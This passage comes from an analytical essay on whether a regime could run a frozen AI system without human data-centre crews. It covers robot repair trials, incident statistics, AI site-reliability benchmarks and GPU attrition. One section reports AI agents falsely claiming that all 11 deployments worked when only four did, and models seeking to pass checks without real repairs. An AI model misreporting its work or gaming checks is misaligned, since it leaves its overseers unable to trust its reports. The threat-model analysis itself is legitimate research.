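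A sensible count for the engineers' check would leave out gardeners, and also builders if the stack is frozen. It would include repair firms and remote operators, along with power and water workers, even though few power and water workers work on AI.

However, power and water workers provide a different kind of protection than the data centre's own crew does. A ruler who replaces his soldiers and clerks with AI still depends on these workers, because they also supply homes, hospitals and barracks. They are also too numerous to vet as carefully as a crew of 300. But a strike that cut off the data centre's electricity might also cut off a city's, and workers may be reluctant to do that to their neighbours. A data centre with its own power plant would be less exposed to a strike on the grid, though it would still need fuel.

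### Meta's trials in Iowa and Ohio

Robots already do some of the simpler jobs in data centres. In 2023 Meta showed motorised carts that could move loaded racks weighing up to 1,500 kg, according to TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks*. It also had wheeled robots that tracked inventory by scanning barcodes. Meta now uses both kinds at sites in Iowa and Virginia. Fortune (2026) reported that data-centre owners have also put robot dogs on patrol.

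Meta has since moved on to repairs. In August 2026 WIRED described its trials after interviewing current and former workers, and TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises the findings. At its Altoona campus in Iowa, Meta has tested a pair of two-armed robots on network cables since June 2025. Their maker, Watney Robotics, is a start-up that demonstrated a laundry-folding robot in 2023, according to the Russian trade press report *Meta внедряет роботов в ЦОД для замены людей* (ServerNews, 2026). The robots work under human supervision and are slower than technicians.

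At the Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, Meta is testing machines from the engineering company ABB that reseat components. Each machine has four wheels, a lift and an arm with six joints. Meta is also testing an arm from the robot maker Kinova that turns servers off and on. A much simpler device presses the power button on a small computer when someone sends it a command.

These robots still need a lot of help from people. According to tbreak, a technology site, workers open doors for them and guide them between buildings. The inventory robots struggle with corners and with cables on the floor. Meta is also testing them as inspectors, but their cameras can't tell a red indicator light from a green one, so people have to check some of the lights. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that workers complained the robots spent too much time charging.

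AI equipment is even harder for robots to handle. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not equipped for the cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, the kind of hardware a ruler's AI might run on. Helen Oleynikova, who heads the robotics company Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution." She may have reasons to be hard on competitors, but nothing WIRED found at Meta contradicts her.

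Meta has not announced when it will use the repair robots more widely. Eric Xu, one of its senior robotics managers, has said that its long-term goals include using robots for preventive maintenance and incident response. The company says it needs more workers, and it trains thousands of people a year in electrical, mechanical and plumbing work. Meta is building so fast that it could employ more technicians in total even if robots reduced the number needed at each site.

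### Where the 80% estimate comes from

One Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of the workload in some roles. Many reports on the trials use this figure to say that robots could replace 80% of the work, but Techstrong IT points out that it was not an official Meta projection.

Other accounts changed the estimate when they repeated it. Wilkins (2026), in *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers Being Weak Job*, linked it to the Kinova arm, which Meta is testing on power switches, and applied it to the workload of whole facilities. TechRadar wrote of robots replacing 80% of human roles. Information Age described cable and button work as 80% of many workers' days, which makes the estimate sound like a measurement of technicians' current work.

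The worker may well be right about those roles, since someone who does the job knows how much of it is cable work. But the estimate assumes that the robot works, and removing 80% of the tasks would not necessarily remove 80% of the people. Suppose five technicians cover one post around the clock and a robot takes over four fifths of their work. If the rest could all wait for the day shift, one person could do it. If some of it is urgent, or the robot gets stuck at night, the site still needs someone there at all hours, which takes four or five people.

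### How well robots handle cables

Microsoft's researchers have built robots for the repair steps described earlier. One removes a transceiver without pressing on nearby cables, and another cleans and inspects the fibres. The whole operation took a few minutes in 2024. The cleaning robot could inspect eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, but called for human help when it could not get a part clean enough.

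Hong and colleagues rank automation on a scale from 0, where people do everything, to 4, where machines make every repair without supervision. They were working on robots between levels 2 and 3, which do particular tasks with some human supervision. They expected it to be many years before an entire data centre could maintain itself. They wrote that even at level 4, people might still oversee the work from elsewhere on the site.

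*Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how reliable such robots are, carried out at the chipmaker Analog Devices. Using a board built to imitate the crowded ports of a data-centre switch, a robot arm had to pull out one cable, wipe its end on a cleaning pad and put it back in the same port. The researchers trained the robot on about 100 human demonstrations of each step, then tried six combinations of cameras and software 48 times each. The best combination scored 76%.

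That score overstates how often the robot finished the job, because it averages success at gripping the cable with success at putting it back. The robots with adequate cameras gripped the cable in 88% to 98% of attempts. If the best one was in that range, it must have finished the whole job in only 26 to 31 of its 48 attempts, or 54% to 65%. The researchers also left the neighbouring ports empty, because the robot's two-fingered gripper was too clumsy to work among other cables. The robot failed when they removed a red block from the background or let its own cable hang differently.

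Robots do better in factories, where conditions vary less. Nvidia and Foxconn's server-assembly robots connect cables successfully in 90% to 95% of attempts, according to ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»*, but Nvidia does not consider the technology ready for mass use.

Companies could also make the work easier for robots by changing the equipment. Nvidia's newer racks need less manual work, and the Japanese technology company SoftBank has proposed racks without cables that machines could service, according to ServerNews. A regime that froze its AI before buying such racks would have to keep maintaining its older ones. It would also have to maintain the robots, which break down too and whose makers could refuse to support them.

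### Which jobs still need people

| Work | State in autumn 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faults and fixing some of them through software | Routine | Repair what software can't fix |
| Moving racks and tracking inventory | In use at some Meta sites | Open doors and move robots between buildings |
| Security patrols | In use at some data centres | Deal with what the robots find |
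| Turning servers off and on by hand, reseating parts | On trial | Supervise, and do most of the work |
| Swapping network cables | On trial | Supervise, and do most of the work |
| Cleaning optical fibres | Working prototypes | Step in when cleaning fails |
| Cabling GB300 systems | Beyond Meta's robots | All of it |
| Laying new fibre through cable trunks | No clear demonstration | All of it |
| Repairing pumps, turbines and switchgear | Not part of any of these trials | All of it |

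The entry on new fibre is the least certain. Microsoft Research now lists fibre installation among the tasks its robots perform, but that could mean plugging in a cable rather than threading one through a building.

The last row matters most for the engineers' check. The repair trials all concern computers and their cables. A broken cable usually affects only a few machines, whereas a fault in the cooling or switchgear could stop the whole site. Even if robots did all the cable work, a ruler would still need electricians, mechanics and turbine operators. Julie Toth, an economist who studies data-centre investment, told Information Age that some human supervision would always be necessary because of dangers such as the diesel stored for generators. "Always" is probably too strong, but no company has yet shown how to run a site without it.

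AI may make technicians easier to replace before robots can do their jobs. One Meta worker complained that the company no longer wanted people who could solve complex problems, only "smart hands" who could follow AI's instructions without making mistakes (Sheera, 2026, *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres*). This is one person's view in a workforce with low morale, but the job it describes resembles the arrangement Cotra and Lee discussed, in which an AI directs unskilled workers through earpieces. The site would need about as many people as before. But if the AI could diagnose the faults, a ruler could replace a striking technician with almost anyone careful and willing to follow instructions, and the time to replace the crew might fall from months to days.

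## How much engineering does an unchanged AI service need, and can AI do it?

An AI service can fail even when all its hardware works. Programs crash, memory fills up and wrong settings block requests, and somebody has to notice and fix the problem. Technology companies give this job to site reliability engineers (SREs), who take turns on call. They are harder to replace than electricians. Google writes in *Chapter 1*, the introduction to its SRE handbook, that 50% to 60% of its SREs passed its ordinary hiring process for software engineers. The others came close to that standard and also had rarer skills, mostly in networking and the inner workings of the Unix operating system.

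A ruler with a frozen stack needs fewer of these engineers than a company that keeps improving its product, because he releases no new versions. How many fewer depends on how much of their work comes from changes, and on how much of the rest AI can do.

### How a model is served

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025, all Microsoft engineers) describes the platform on which Microsoft runs AI models for its customers. Each request passes through three programs, including a gateway, which receives it from the customer's software, and a load balancer, which then chooses which copy of the model should answer. The load balancer checks which copies are healthy and have capacity left, groups requests so that the chips can process several at once, and limits how much text can wait in the queue.

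The third program, the inference engine, runs the model. It loads the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) into the accelerators' memory and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To avoid processing the whole conversation again for each new token, it keeps intermediate results in a cache. Long conversations take up a lot of this cache, so a few of them can exhaust an engine's memory.

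A cluster scheduler assigns copies to machines and starts a new copy when one fails. Microsoft uses Kubernetes, a popular open-source scheduler. Other software stores the settings for all these programs, and an error in the settings can stop the service even while every program is running.

### What goes wrong

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu examined all 156 serious incidents on the platform between April and June 2025, about 1.7 a day, and sorted them by cause. The last column of the table is an inference from the faults they list, not one of their findings.

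| Cause | Incidents | Share | Common faults | What a freeze would probably prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Requests that time out, exhausted memory or processing capacity, crashes | Little, unless the owner also limits use |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Wrong deployment settings, faulty machines, failed communication between machines | Most wrong settings, but no hardware faults |
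| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Wrong or missing headers, the labels that travel with each request | Nearly all of it |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems during releases, badly set alerts | Some of it |

Monitoring software detected 115 of the incidents (74%) before a customer reported them. In 75 cases (48%), engineers only watched, usually because the fault was temporary or cleared up by itself. They fixed 44 (28%) with a hotfix, an urgent change to code or settings. In 15 cases they added capacity, in 14 they restarted machines or moved work between them, in seven they sent traffic elsewhere, and in one they deleted a faulty deployment.

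Even in the half of the incidents where waiting was enough, someone had to decide that it was safe to wait. Some incidents took even Microsoft's engineers a long time. A quarter lasted more than about 32 hours in April and more than 49 hours in May.

Microsoft's customers noticed less of this because 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address at which customers reach a particular model. A regime that ran a single model behind a single address wouldn't have that protection. On the other hand, a frozen service might have less trouble with capacity than Microsoft's growing platform, whose text output rose by about 27% between April and June.

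A second study of Microsoft's AI services, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), found more gaps in the monitoring. People detected 38.3% of the incidents, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the AI incidents, but only 7.6% of the remedies involved changing code. Engineers in a hurry prefer quicker remedies such as a rollback, which returns the service to an earlier version.

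### How much work a freeze removes

Engineers cause many incidents by changing a system that was working. Google found that roughly 70% of its outages came from changes to a live system, according to Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book*. The figure may not hold elsewhere. *Incidents*, an article by an engineer who analysed incidents at large companies, also lists change as the most common trigger, but attributes only about a third of the impact on customers to it. Google's figure is a share of outages, while the article's is a share of customer impact. The article's author also warns that another sample might give different results.

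*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Ghosh and colleagues of serious incidents at a large cloud service. Code bugs caused 27.0% of the incidents, faulty deployments 13.2% and configuration bugs 12.5%. Some of these bugs may have been in the code for years before something triggered them. A freeze prevents new bugs but doesn't remove existing ones.

Microsoft's AI incidents suggest a lower figure. Model configuration failures, wrong deployment settings and problems during releases account for about 35 of the 156 incidents, or 22%. Timeouts and exhausted resources account for another 65 or so (42%). A freeze alone wouldn't prevent those, but rationing that kept schools and shops off the system could probably prevent many of them. A freeze would therefore probably prevent between a fifth and two thirds of serious incidents, and adding rationing would prevent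 more.

Companies also deliberately tolerate some outages. Under an error budget, a team decides in advance how much failure is acceptable and uses that allowance to release features faster. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* calls an outage under this approach "an expected part of the process of innovation". A regime with no features to release could use the whole allowance to get by with fewer engineers.

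Some engineers doubt that stopping changes makes systems safer. Brush (2020), in *Move Fast to Unbreak Things*, argues that teams who respond to outages by slowing down make further breakage more likely. Her argument is about services that still change, but it partly applies to a frozen service, which will need an occasional change, perhaps because a connected program has a new format. By then, few people may remember how to make one safely. A freeze also takes away the quickest remedy for a failure, which is to undo a recent update.

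### What still fails when nothing changes

Hardware keeps failing. The scheduler can move work away from a broken machine only if another one is free, and Ranganathan and colleagues found that the availability of spare accelerators limited how well this worked. An unchanged service loses its spares over time, so the same fault does more damage in later years.

Demand also varies. In one of Microsoft's cases, a burst of traffic overloaded the machines that process images, while unusual request settings overwhelmed others. The engineers capped the queue and limited individual customers. A regime that used AI to police a country would see its heaviest demand during unrest, when turning requests away would harm it most.

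Other faults happen simply because time passes. Programs identify themselves to each other with digital certificates, and when a certificate expires, other programs won't connect. In December 2018, millions of customers of the British mobile network O2 lost data service for most of a day, and Ericsson, which supplied the equipment, blamed an expired certificate in its software. Programs also write logs of what they do, and if nobody deletes the old ones, the disk can fill up and a program may stop. Skipping security updates would save work but make the system easier to attack.

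An owner can automate certificate renewals and log deletion with ordinary scripts, as many companies already do. Unexpected faults are harder to handle, but even these tend to repeat. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) reports that, in a year of incidents at a Microsoft email service, faults with the same or similar causes often came back within a short time. In a frozen service, the old repair should keep working because the software around it stays the same.

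### Twitter after the 2022 layoffs

Twitter is the best-known example of a large online service that lost most of its staff and kept running. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and told the BBC in April 2023 that he had cut its staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. People could still post and read messages on most days, but the service became less reliable. The New York Times reported that NetBlocks, which tracks internet disruptions, counted at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022.

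Twitter kept changing during those months. Musk introduced paid verification, redesigned the main feed and closed a data centre. In March 2023, links and images stopped working across the site, which he blamed on a small change to the interface that other programs use to access Twitter. Some of the outages therefore came from the changes rather than the lack of staff, and an unchanged Twitter might have been more reliable with the same 1,500 people, or as reliable with fewer.

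The number of dismissals also overstates the loss of engineers, because many of those who left worked in sales, content moderation and other jobs that don't keep servers running. Musk could also choose many of the people he kept, whereas an employer can't choose who joins a walkout, and everyone who understands a crucial program might leave.

### How well AI repairs a broken service

Researchers test how well AI agents operate a small online service by building one, breaking part of it, and giving an agent tools to inspect and repair the service. Three such tests from 2026 differ mainly in how many faults the agent faces at once and how strictly the researchers check its repairs.

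*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 90 problems, including wrong network settings, overloaded services and disk errors. The researchers ran each problem three times with several combinations of agent and model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it both identified and repaired the fault in 60.7% of runs, compared with about 27% for the weakest combination. Claude Code's success rate fell to 53.7% in runs with harmless background disturbances, such as an unrelated program restarting. Agents tended to treat the first abnormality they found as the cause.

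The results were worst on the kinds of fault that an unchanged service would still have. Claude Code's success rate was 60.8% on problems taken from older tests but 28.2% on 13 problems with types of failure those tests lacked, such as hardware faults and several faults at once. The sample is small, and Claude Code did better on these 13 problems with background disturbances than without, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In one problem, a disk sometimes returned errors. Claude Code and Stratus, an agent designed for this work, blamed the application every time and never proposed examining the disk.

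In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 harder repairs. Each agent had an hour to fix a working copy of an office chat system, an online shop or a business management program. The researchers then kept traffic flowing, restarted the affected part or triggered the fault again. They also checked that the agent had changed only what it was allowed to. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra with a high reasoning setting, succeeded in 64.3% of attempts. Averaged over all reasoning settings, Astra scored 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54%, and the other eight models scored between 26% and 44%.

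In 1,638 attempts, the agents made every change in the reference solution, but 672 of these attempts (41%) still failed. About half of the failures came from stopping too soon, for example while a backlog was still draining or with damaged records still in the database. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes by making a further change that spoiled its own correct repair. Across the eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the success rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest.

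The third test, Tian and colleagues' SRE-Marathon, comes closer to continuous operation. About 60 faults arrive within an hour, with an average of six active at a time and a peak of 11. Every two minutes the agent receives the alerts so far, with no other notice that anything has broken, and has 110 seconds to act. Each fault disappears after four to 12 minutes, whether or not the agent has fixed it. The agent earns a third of the credit for linking alerts to a fault, a third for naming its cause, and a third for repairing it in time.

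The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. That score came almost entirely from the first two steps, because no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. A set of fixed rules with no AI model came second with 33.5. Some agents made things worse, including one that left users with 50% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had intervened. The researchers used two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and kept the cost below $8 a run. The strongest models of late 2026 might do considerably better.

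| Test | What the agent faces | Strongest result | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym, by Clark and colleagues | One problem at a time, starting from a fresh system | 60.7% diagnosed and repaired | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 |
| Incident-Arena, by Fu and colleagues | One repair in an hour, checked under load and after a restart or repeated trigger | 64.3% repaired | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and eight others |
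| SRE-Marathon, by Tian and colleagues | About 60 overlapping faults in an hour | 41.3 points out of 100, with at most 2.4% repaired | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna |

None of the three tests gave the same problems to people. Fu and colleagues cite one that did, DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults on live databases, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

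Companies that use AI for this work still seem to keep people in charge of it. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 AI systems in research published up to August 2026. Fourteen only gave advice to human operators, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within narrow limits. No controlled comparison showed that either of those two improved a live service.

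### Learning from repeated faults

AI operators might do better on a frozen service than these tests suggest, because they could reuse earlier repairs. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, built an agent that writes itself instructions after each repair and a short program that detects the fault. Ordinary code then watches the service, and the AI model runs only when one of these programs raises an alarm.

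They tested the system on 200 incidents using Claude Sonnet 4.6. It repaired recurring faults 52% faster than an agent without memory, but its overall success rate was only slightly higher, at 65.4% versus 62.7%. An agent that searched raw records of past incidents succeeded in only 31.8% of cases, partly because it fixated on old explanations that didn't apply.

### Why a score on single incidents overstates readiness

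Testing an agent on one fault at a time leaves out much of an operator's work, because the agent knows that something is broken and its earlier mistakes don't carry over to the next problem. Tian and colleagues tested the same agent, running on Kimi K2.5, with different numbers of faults per run. It repaired 50% of faults in runs with five, 18% in runs with ten and 0.6% in runs with about 60. The shorter runs also gave it more time per fault, so the number of faults explains only part of the drop.

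The same test makes ordinary operation look harder than it is. At the rate Microsoft had serious incidents in 2025, 60 would take about five weeks to occur, though Microsoft also had many lesser faults. Fu and colleagues also chose tasks to expose the weaknesses of leading models, so an AI would probably succeed more often on routine faults.

A success rate that looks high for one incident can still leave a lot of work over a year. Suppose a service has $\lambda$ serious incidents a day, a share $a$ of them needs action, and AI resolves a share $p$ of those. The number left for people each day is

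$$u = \lambda a (1 - p).$$

On Microsoft's platform, $\lambda$ was about 1.7 and $a$ was 81 out of 156, or 52%. If AI resolved 64% of the incidents that needed action, people would handle one about every three days. If freezing the service also halved the number of incidents, they would handle one about every six days. For people to handle only one a year, the AI would have to resolve more than 99% of the incidents that needed action.

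These figures are rough, since a regime with one or two models might have far fewer incidents than Microsoft. A handful of engineers can handle one incident every six days, so the figures suggest that AI operators could already greatly reduce the minimum crew, though not yet to zero. Retrying would help only if the AI's failures were random. If it failed because it didn't think to check the disk, it would probably fail the same way each time.

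An owner without engineers would also have to trust the AI's reports on its own work. Li and colleagues asked an agent to set up 11 applications from their source code. Working alone, it reported success on all 11, but only four worked. When a second agent wrote independent health checks, all 11 worked. Fu and colleagues found that all the models they tested sometimes looked for ways to pass the checks without making a proper repair. An engineer reading the logs might notice this, but an owner who sees only that the checks passed probably wouldn't.

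### The restart problem

An AI that repairs the service it runs on can't act once that service is completely down. While some copies of the model still work, they can diagnose and restart the others. If the last copy stops, someone or something else has to bring the service back. The machines need power first, then a working network and storage, then a running scheduler before an engine can load the model.

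Scripts can restart machines in a fixed order, but they fail if something unexpected happens. Systems also come to depend on one another without anyone noticing. For example, the passwords for the storage system may be on a server that won't start until the storage does.

Facebook's engineers had this kind of trouble on 4 October 2021, when a command issued during maintenance disconnected the company's data centres and took its services offline for about six hours. According to the company's account, the engineers couldn't reach the machines remotely, and the outage had disabled many of the tools they normally used to investigate outages. Although Facebook had thousands of engineers, it had to send some of them to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down.

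A separate backup would solve much of the problem. It would need only enough accelerators to run one copy of a capable model while it repaired the main system, not enough to serve a whole country. It would also need its own power, network connection, passwords and copy of the model, and a way to control the failed machines. Some repairs would still require physical work on site. If the regime saved money by giving the backup a weaker model, the backup would be worse at repairs, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the weaker models in Incident-Arena shows.

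A backup helps only if the same fault doesn't stop both systems. Two identical frozen copies contain the same bugs, and their certificates may expire on the same day. Suppose total failures come at random, on average once every ten years. Without a backup, the chance of at least one within ten years would be 63%. With a backup that shared the fault in one case out of ten, the chance that both would be down at some point in that period would be about 10%. These rates are invented, but they show that the value of a backup depends mostly on how different it is from the main system. Keeping it different takes extra work, because someone has to maintain two kinds of system.

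A regime could instead keep a few people who know how to restart everything from nothing. In most years they would have little to do and little bargaining power, but after a total failure the regime would depend on them entirely until the service came back.

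## How long would installed chips last with no new ones?

Operators can't revive a burned-out chip the way they can restart a crashed program, so a regime that freezes its AI and gets no new accelerators has only those already installed or in storage. How long it can run without a chip factory depends on its attrition rate, the share of installed accelerators it loses for good each year. The figures people use for this rate differ more than tenfold, mostly because they measure different things.

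### Why companies retire chips that still work

Owners stop using a chip when it breaks, when it costs more to run than it earns, or when they would rather use the space and electricity for a newer one. Only breakage limits a ruler who cannot or will not buy more chips, because he, unlike a cloud company, has no newer model to replace an old chip with.

In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Goedecke gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which supposedly does five times as much work as the older A100 for twice the electricity. A company short of power might therefore throw out working A100s. A regime that couldn't buy B100s would keep its A100s running, and their lower efficiency would matter only if it had better uses for the power.

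Goedecke also traced the popular claim that AI chips last at most three years under heavy use to an anonymous investor's post on Twitter. The post quoted an unnamed Google architect, who was probably paid for the interview. Public statements by large operators suggest that chips last longer. Google has said it runs eight-year-old TPUs, its own accelerators, at full utilisation. In February 2026 the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, claimed that AWS had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia began making in 2020.

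The AWS claim is weaker evidence than it sounds. A server can stay in service if technicians replace its failed chips, and Goedecke admits that AWS might have a stock of unused A100s for this. The claim shows that chips can be worth running after five years or more, but not how many failed in that time.

### What happened to the chips in Titan

The most detailed public record of accelerators ageing comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. People cite two very different figures for the GPUs' survival.

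*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy from the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes that the world's stock of computing hardware shrinks by around 30% a year, citing the Titan study. At that rate, only 17% of Titan's GPUs would have been left after six years. Goedecke, reading a chart from the same study, found that more than 90% of the GPUs in some positions were still working at that age.

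The Titan records support neither figure as a rate for the whole machine. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of service, where one GPU-year is one GPU installed for one year. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) counts 4,220 failures among the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016, or 22%. In 3,093 cases the GPU had memory errors it could not correct, and in 1,127 it lost its connection to the rest of the computer. Dividing these failures by the total GPU-years gives an average loss of about 4% a year. The true average for these older cards is somewhat higher, because the total also includes years served by newer cards, few of which failed.

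This count could still be too low, because Oak Ridge removed thousands of GPUs that it expected to fail soon. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that it had replaced about 9,500 by July 2017. Even if all of them had already failed, Titan would have lost half its GPUs in about four and a half years, or roughly 16% a year. At 30% a year it would have lost three quarters, so 30% is much too high as a rate of breakage. Epoch AI explains that its figure reflects obsolescence as well as physical wear, which makes sense for a model of investment but not for a ruler with no newer chips to buy.

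The 90% figure is too optimistic because it covers only the bottom cage of GPUs in each Titan cabinet, a limit Goedecke states. Each cabinet held three stacked cages, and cold air entered from below. Even in the bottom cage, the GPUs in the worst positions had a survival rate of just over 60% after six years. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) found that GPUs in the top cage, farthest from the cooling, lost their connection more often than those below. In some cabinets, more than 15% of GPUs failed this way, compared with 6% across the machine. *SSH-Net* (2026), which analyzed the same records, found lower survival in the top cage for memory errors too.

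An average failure rate also doesn't show when the failures happened. In its early years, Titan had about one GPU failure a week. Failures began to rise in July 2015, and at the peak the machine was losing 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. That is about 80 times the early rate, or 23% of the machine a year. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that the cause was corrosion in a resistor on the circuit board and that the GPU chip itself was sound. Repairing the board was too difficult, so Oak Ridge had to replace the whole unit.

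Titan's operators could not replace all of its GPUs, because Nvidia no longer made that model. The laboratory and its suppliers found or manufactured thousands of replacements and installed them where Nvidia predicted that the old ones would fail next. The operators had Nvidia's help and US Department of Energy funding, and had been running the machine for only about three and a half years. A regime cut off from Nvidia could not have stopped the same defect from spreading through its fleet.

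### What newer AI clusters show

Titan's GPUs date from 2012, and modern accelerators draw far more power. The data on newer chips is less useful for estimating how long chips last, because it mostly covers faults rather than permanent failures.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the serious errors that GPUs reported over 855 days on Delta, a University of Illinois cluster with 1,168 GPUs, including A100s and H100s. Engineers could clear many of these errors by resetting the GPU or rebooting the machine, and they replaced GPUs that kept failing. The average machine was available 99.5% of the time. In the researchers' simulations of larger systems, operators needed 5% to 20% extra machines to cover for those under repair.

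This means that a fleet could decline much faster than its chips wear out if no one is there to reset them. One error on Delta took a machine out of service for 23 hours. Another fault, in a GPU's memory, produced errors for 17 days because no monitoring had prompted anyone to reset the GPU. Delta's chips were also fairly lightly used, with average utilisation of about 51% for the A100s and 20% for the H100s, which were still being introduced.

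Meta's experience is closer to heavy industrial use. While it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, and GPUs or their memory caused half of them, according to 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. If every GPU fault had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have been losing them at

$$\frac{419 \times 0.5}{16{,}384} \times \frac{365}{54} \approx 0.09$$

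or about 9% a year. The real rate of permanent loss was probably lower, since some of those GPUs must have worked again after a reset or repair. On the other hand, 54 days is too short to show any effect of age.

IBM has reported much higher hardware failure rates for its AI clusters, at 2% to 5% a month, or up to 60% a year. But many of those failures were repairable, and a failure in a cluster can be a loose cable or a bad memory module. An owner with technicians and parts would lose far fewer chips. The 60% figure is more relevant to an owner without them, who couldn't repair the machines that failed.

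### How fast a fleet shrinks

If a fleet loses its chips at a constant rate $r$ per year and gets no new ones, the share still working after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = e^{-rt}.$$

The time until only a share $s$ is left follows by solving for $t$:

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{r}.$$

Half the chips remain after $0.69/r$ years and a tenth after $2.3/r$ years.

| Rate per year | Where it comes from | Half left after | A tenth left after | Share left after five years |
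|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Titan's recorded failures, averaged over all its GPU-years | 17 years | 58 years | 82% |
| 0.09 | Meta's Llama 3 cluster, if every GPU fault were permanent | 7.7 years | 26 years | 64% |
| 0.2 | Titan's remaining old GPUs after the 2017 replacements | 3.5 years | 12 years | 37% |
| 0.3 | The GATE model, which includes obsolescence | 2.3 years | 7.7 years | 22% |
| 0.6 | The top of IBM's range, if nobody repaired anything | 1.2 years | 3.8 years | 5% |

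The 0.2 rate comes from Zimmer and colleagues, who estimated that after the replacements, Titan's 9,188 old GPUs were failing at five a day and its 9,500 new ones at one a day, or about 4% a year. The failure rates of two groups of the same model in the same building differed fivefold, depending on their age and whether they had the bad resistor.

For a regime that keeps its technicians, a rate between 0.04 and 0.09 seems the best guess for ordinary years, though a defect can raise it to something like 0.2. At the ordinary rates, a fleet would still have more than 60% of its chips after five years. At rates of 0.3 or 0.6, a frozen stack would last only a few years, but neither rate measures chips that nobody could repair.

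### Why the rate may not stay constant

The formula treats a six-year-old chip as no more likely to fail than a new one. Real equipment usually has a spell of early failures from bad parts, then some quiet years, then a rise as it wears out. Engineers often describe this with the Weibull distribution, in which the surviving share is

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\eta)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $\eta$ sets the timescale and $\beta$ sets how the failure rate changes with age. If $\beta = 1$, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to the one above. If $\beta > 1$, old chips fail more often than young ones.

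Min and colleagues fitted the Weibull distribution to Titan's lost connections, and their estimate corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 5. At that value, a chip's failure rate rises 16-fold each time its age doubles. Suppose two fleets have each lost half their chips by year six, one with a constant failure rate and the other along a Weibull curve with $\beta = 5$. After three years, the first has 71% of its chips left and the second has 98%. After eight years, the first has 40% left and the second has 5%.

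A regime with the second fleet would have good reason to feel safe for several years, then lose most of its capacity over the next two or three. It would get little warning from its own failure records. Titan's operators had expected one failure a day but saw only one a week until the corrosion set in. A regime whose chips were all the same model, bought in the same year, would be especially vulnerable, because a hidden defect would affect most of them at about the same age.

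But the value of 5 describes one bad component in one generation of GPUs, and other chips may wear out more gradually. Titan's memory errors also came in two groups, with one peak at around three and a half years and others later. Min and colleagues suggest the groups had different causes. Once the GPUs with the fast-acting fault were gone, the rest might have lasted much longer than the steep part of the curve implied.

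A data centre's cooling adds to the uncertainty because it affects how soon chips fail and which ones fail first. Nobody has published survival data on H100s or newer chips after six years of heavy use, because they have not existed that long.

### How an owner could make the stock last

The most effective protection is to own far more chips than the service needs. If a regime starts with $k$ times the capacity it requires, it can wait until the fleet has shrunk to $1/k$ of its size, which takes

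$$T = \frac{\ln k}{r}$$

years. With twice the capacity it needs and a loss rate of 0.09, it has 7.7 years. With four times the capacity it has 15 years, and with ten times, 26. Each doubling of the stock buys the same additional time, so the last few years are very expensive. A regime that rationed its AI to the police and army might start with a large surplus without buying anything.

Keeping some chips in storage can make the supply last longer. Suppose the regime has twice as many chips as it needs, runs half of them, and replaces each failed chip with a stored one. At a loss rate of 0.09 a year, it has enough chips for 11 years, compared with 7.7 if it ran them all from the start. After that, the number of running chips begins to fall. The calculation assumes that stored chips don't age, which is doubtful for faults like Titan's, since corrosion can continue in a card that is switched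 off.

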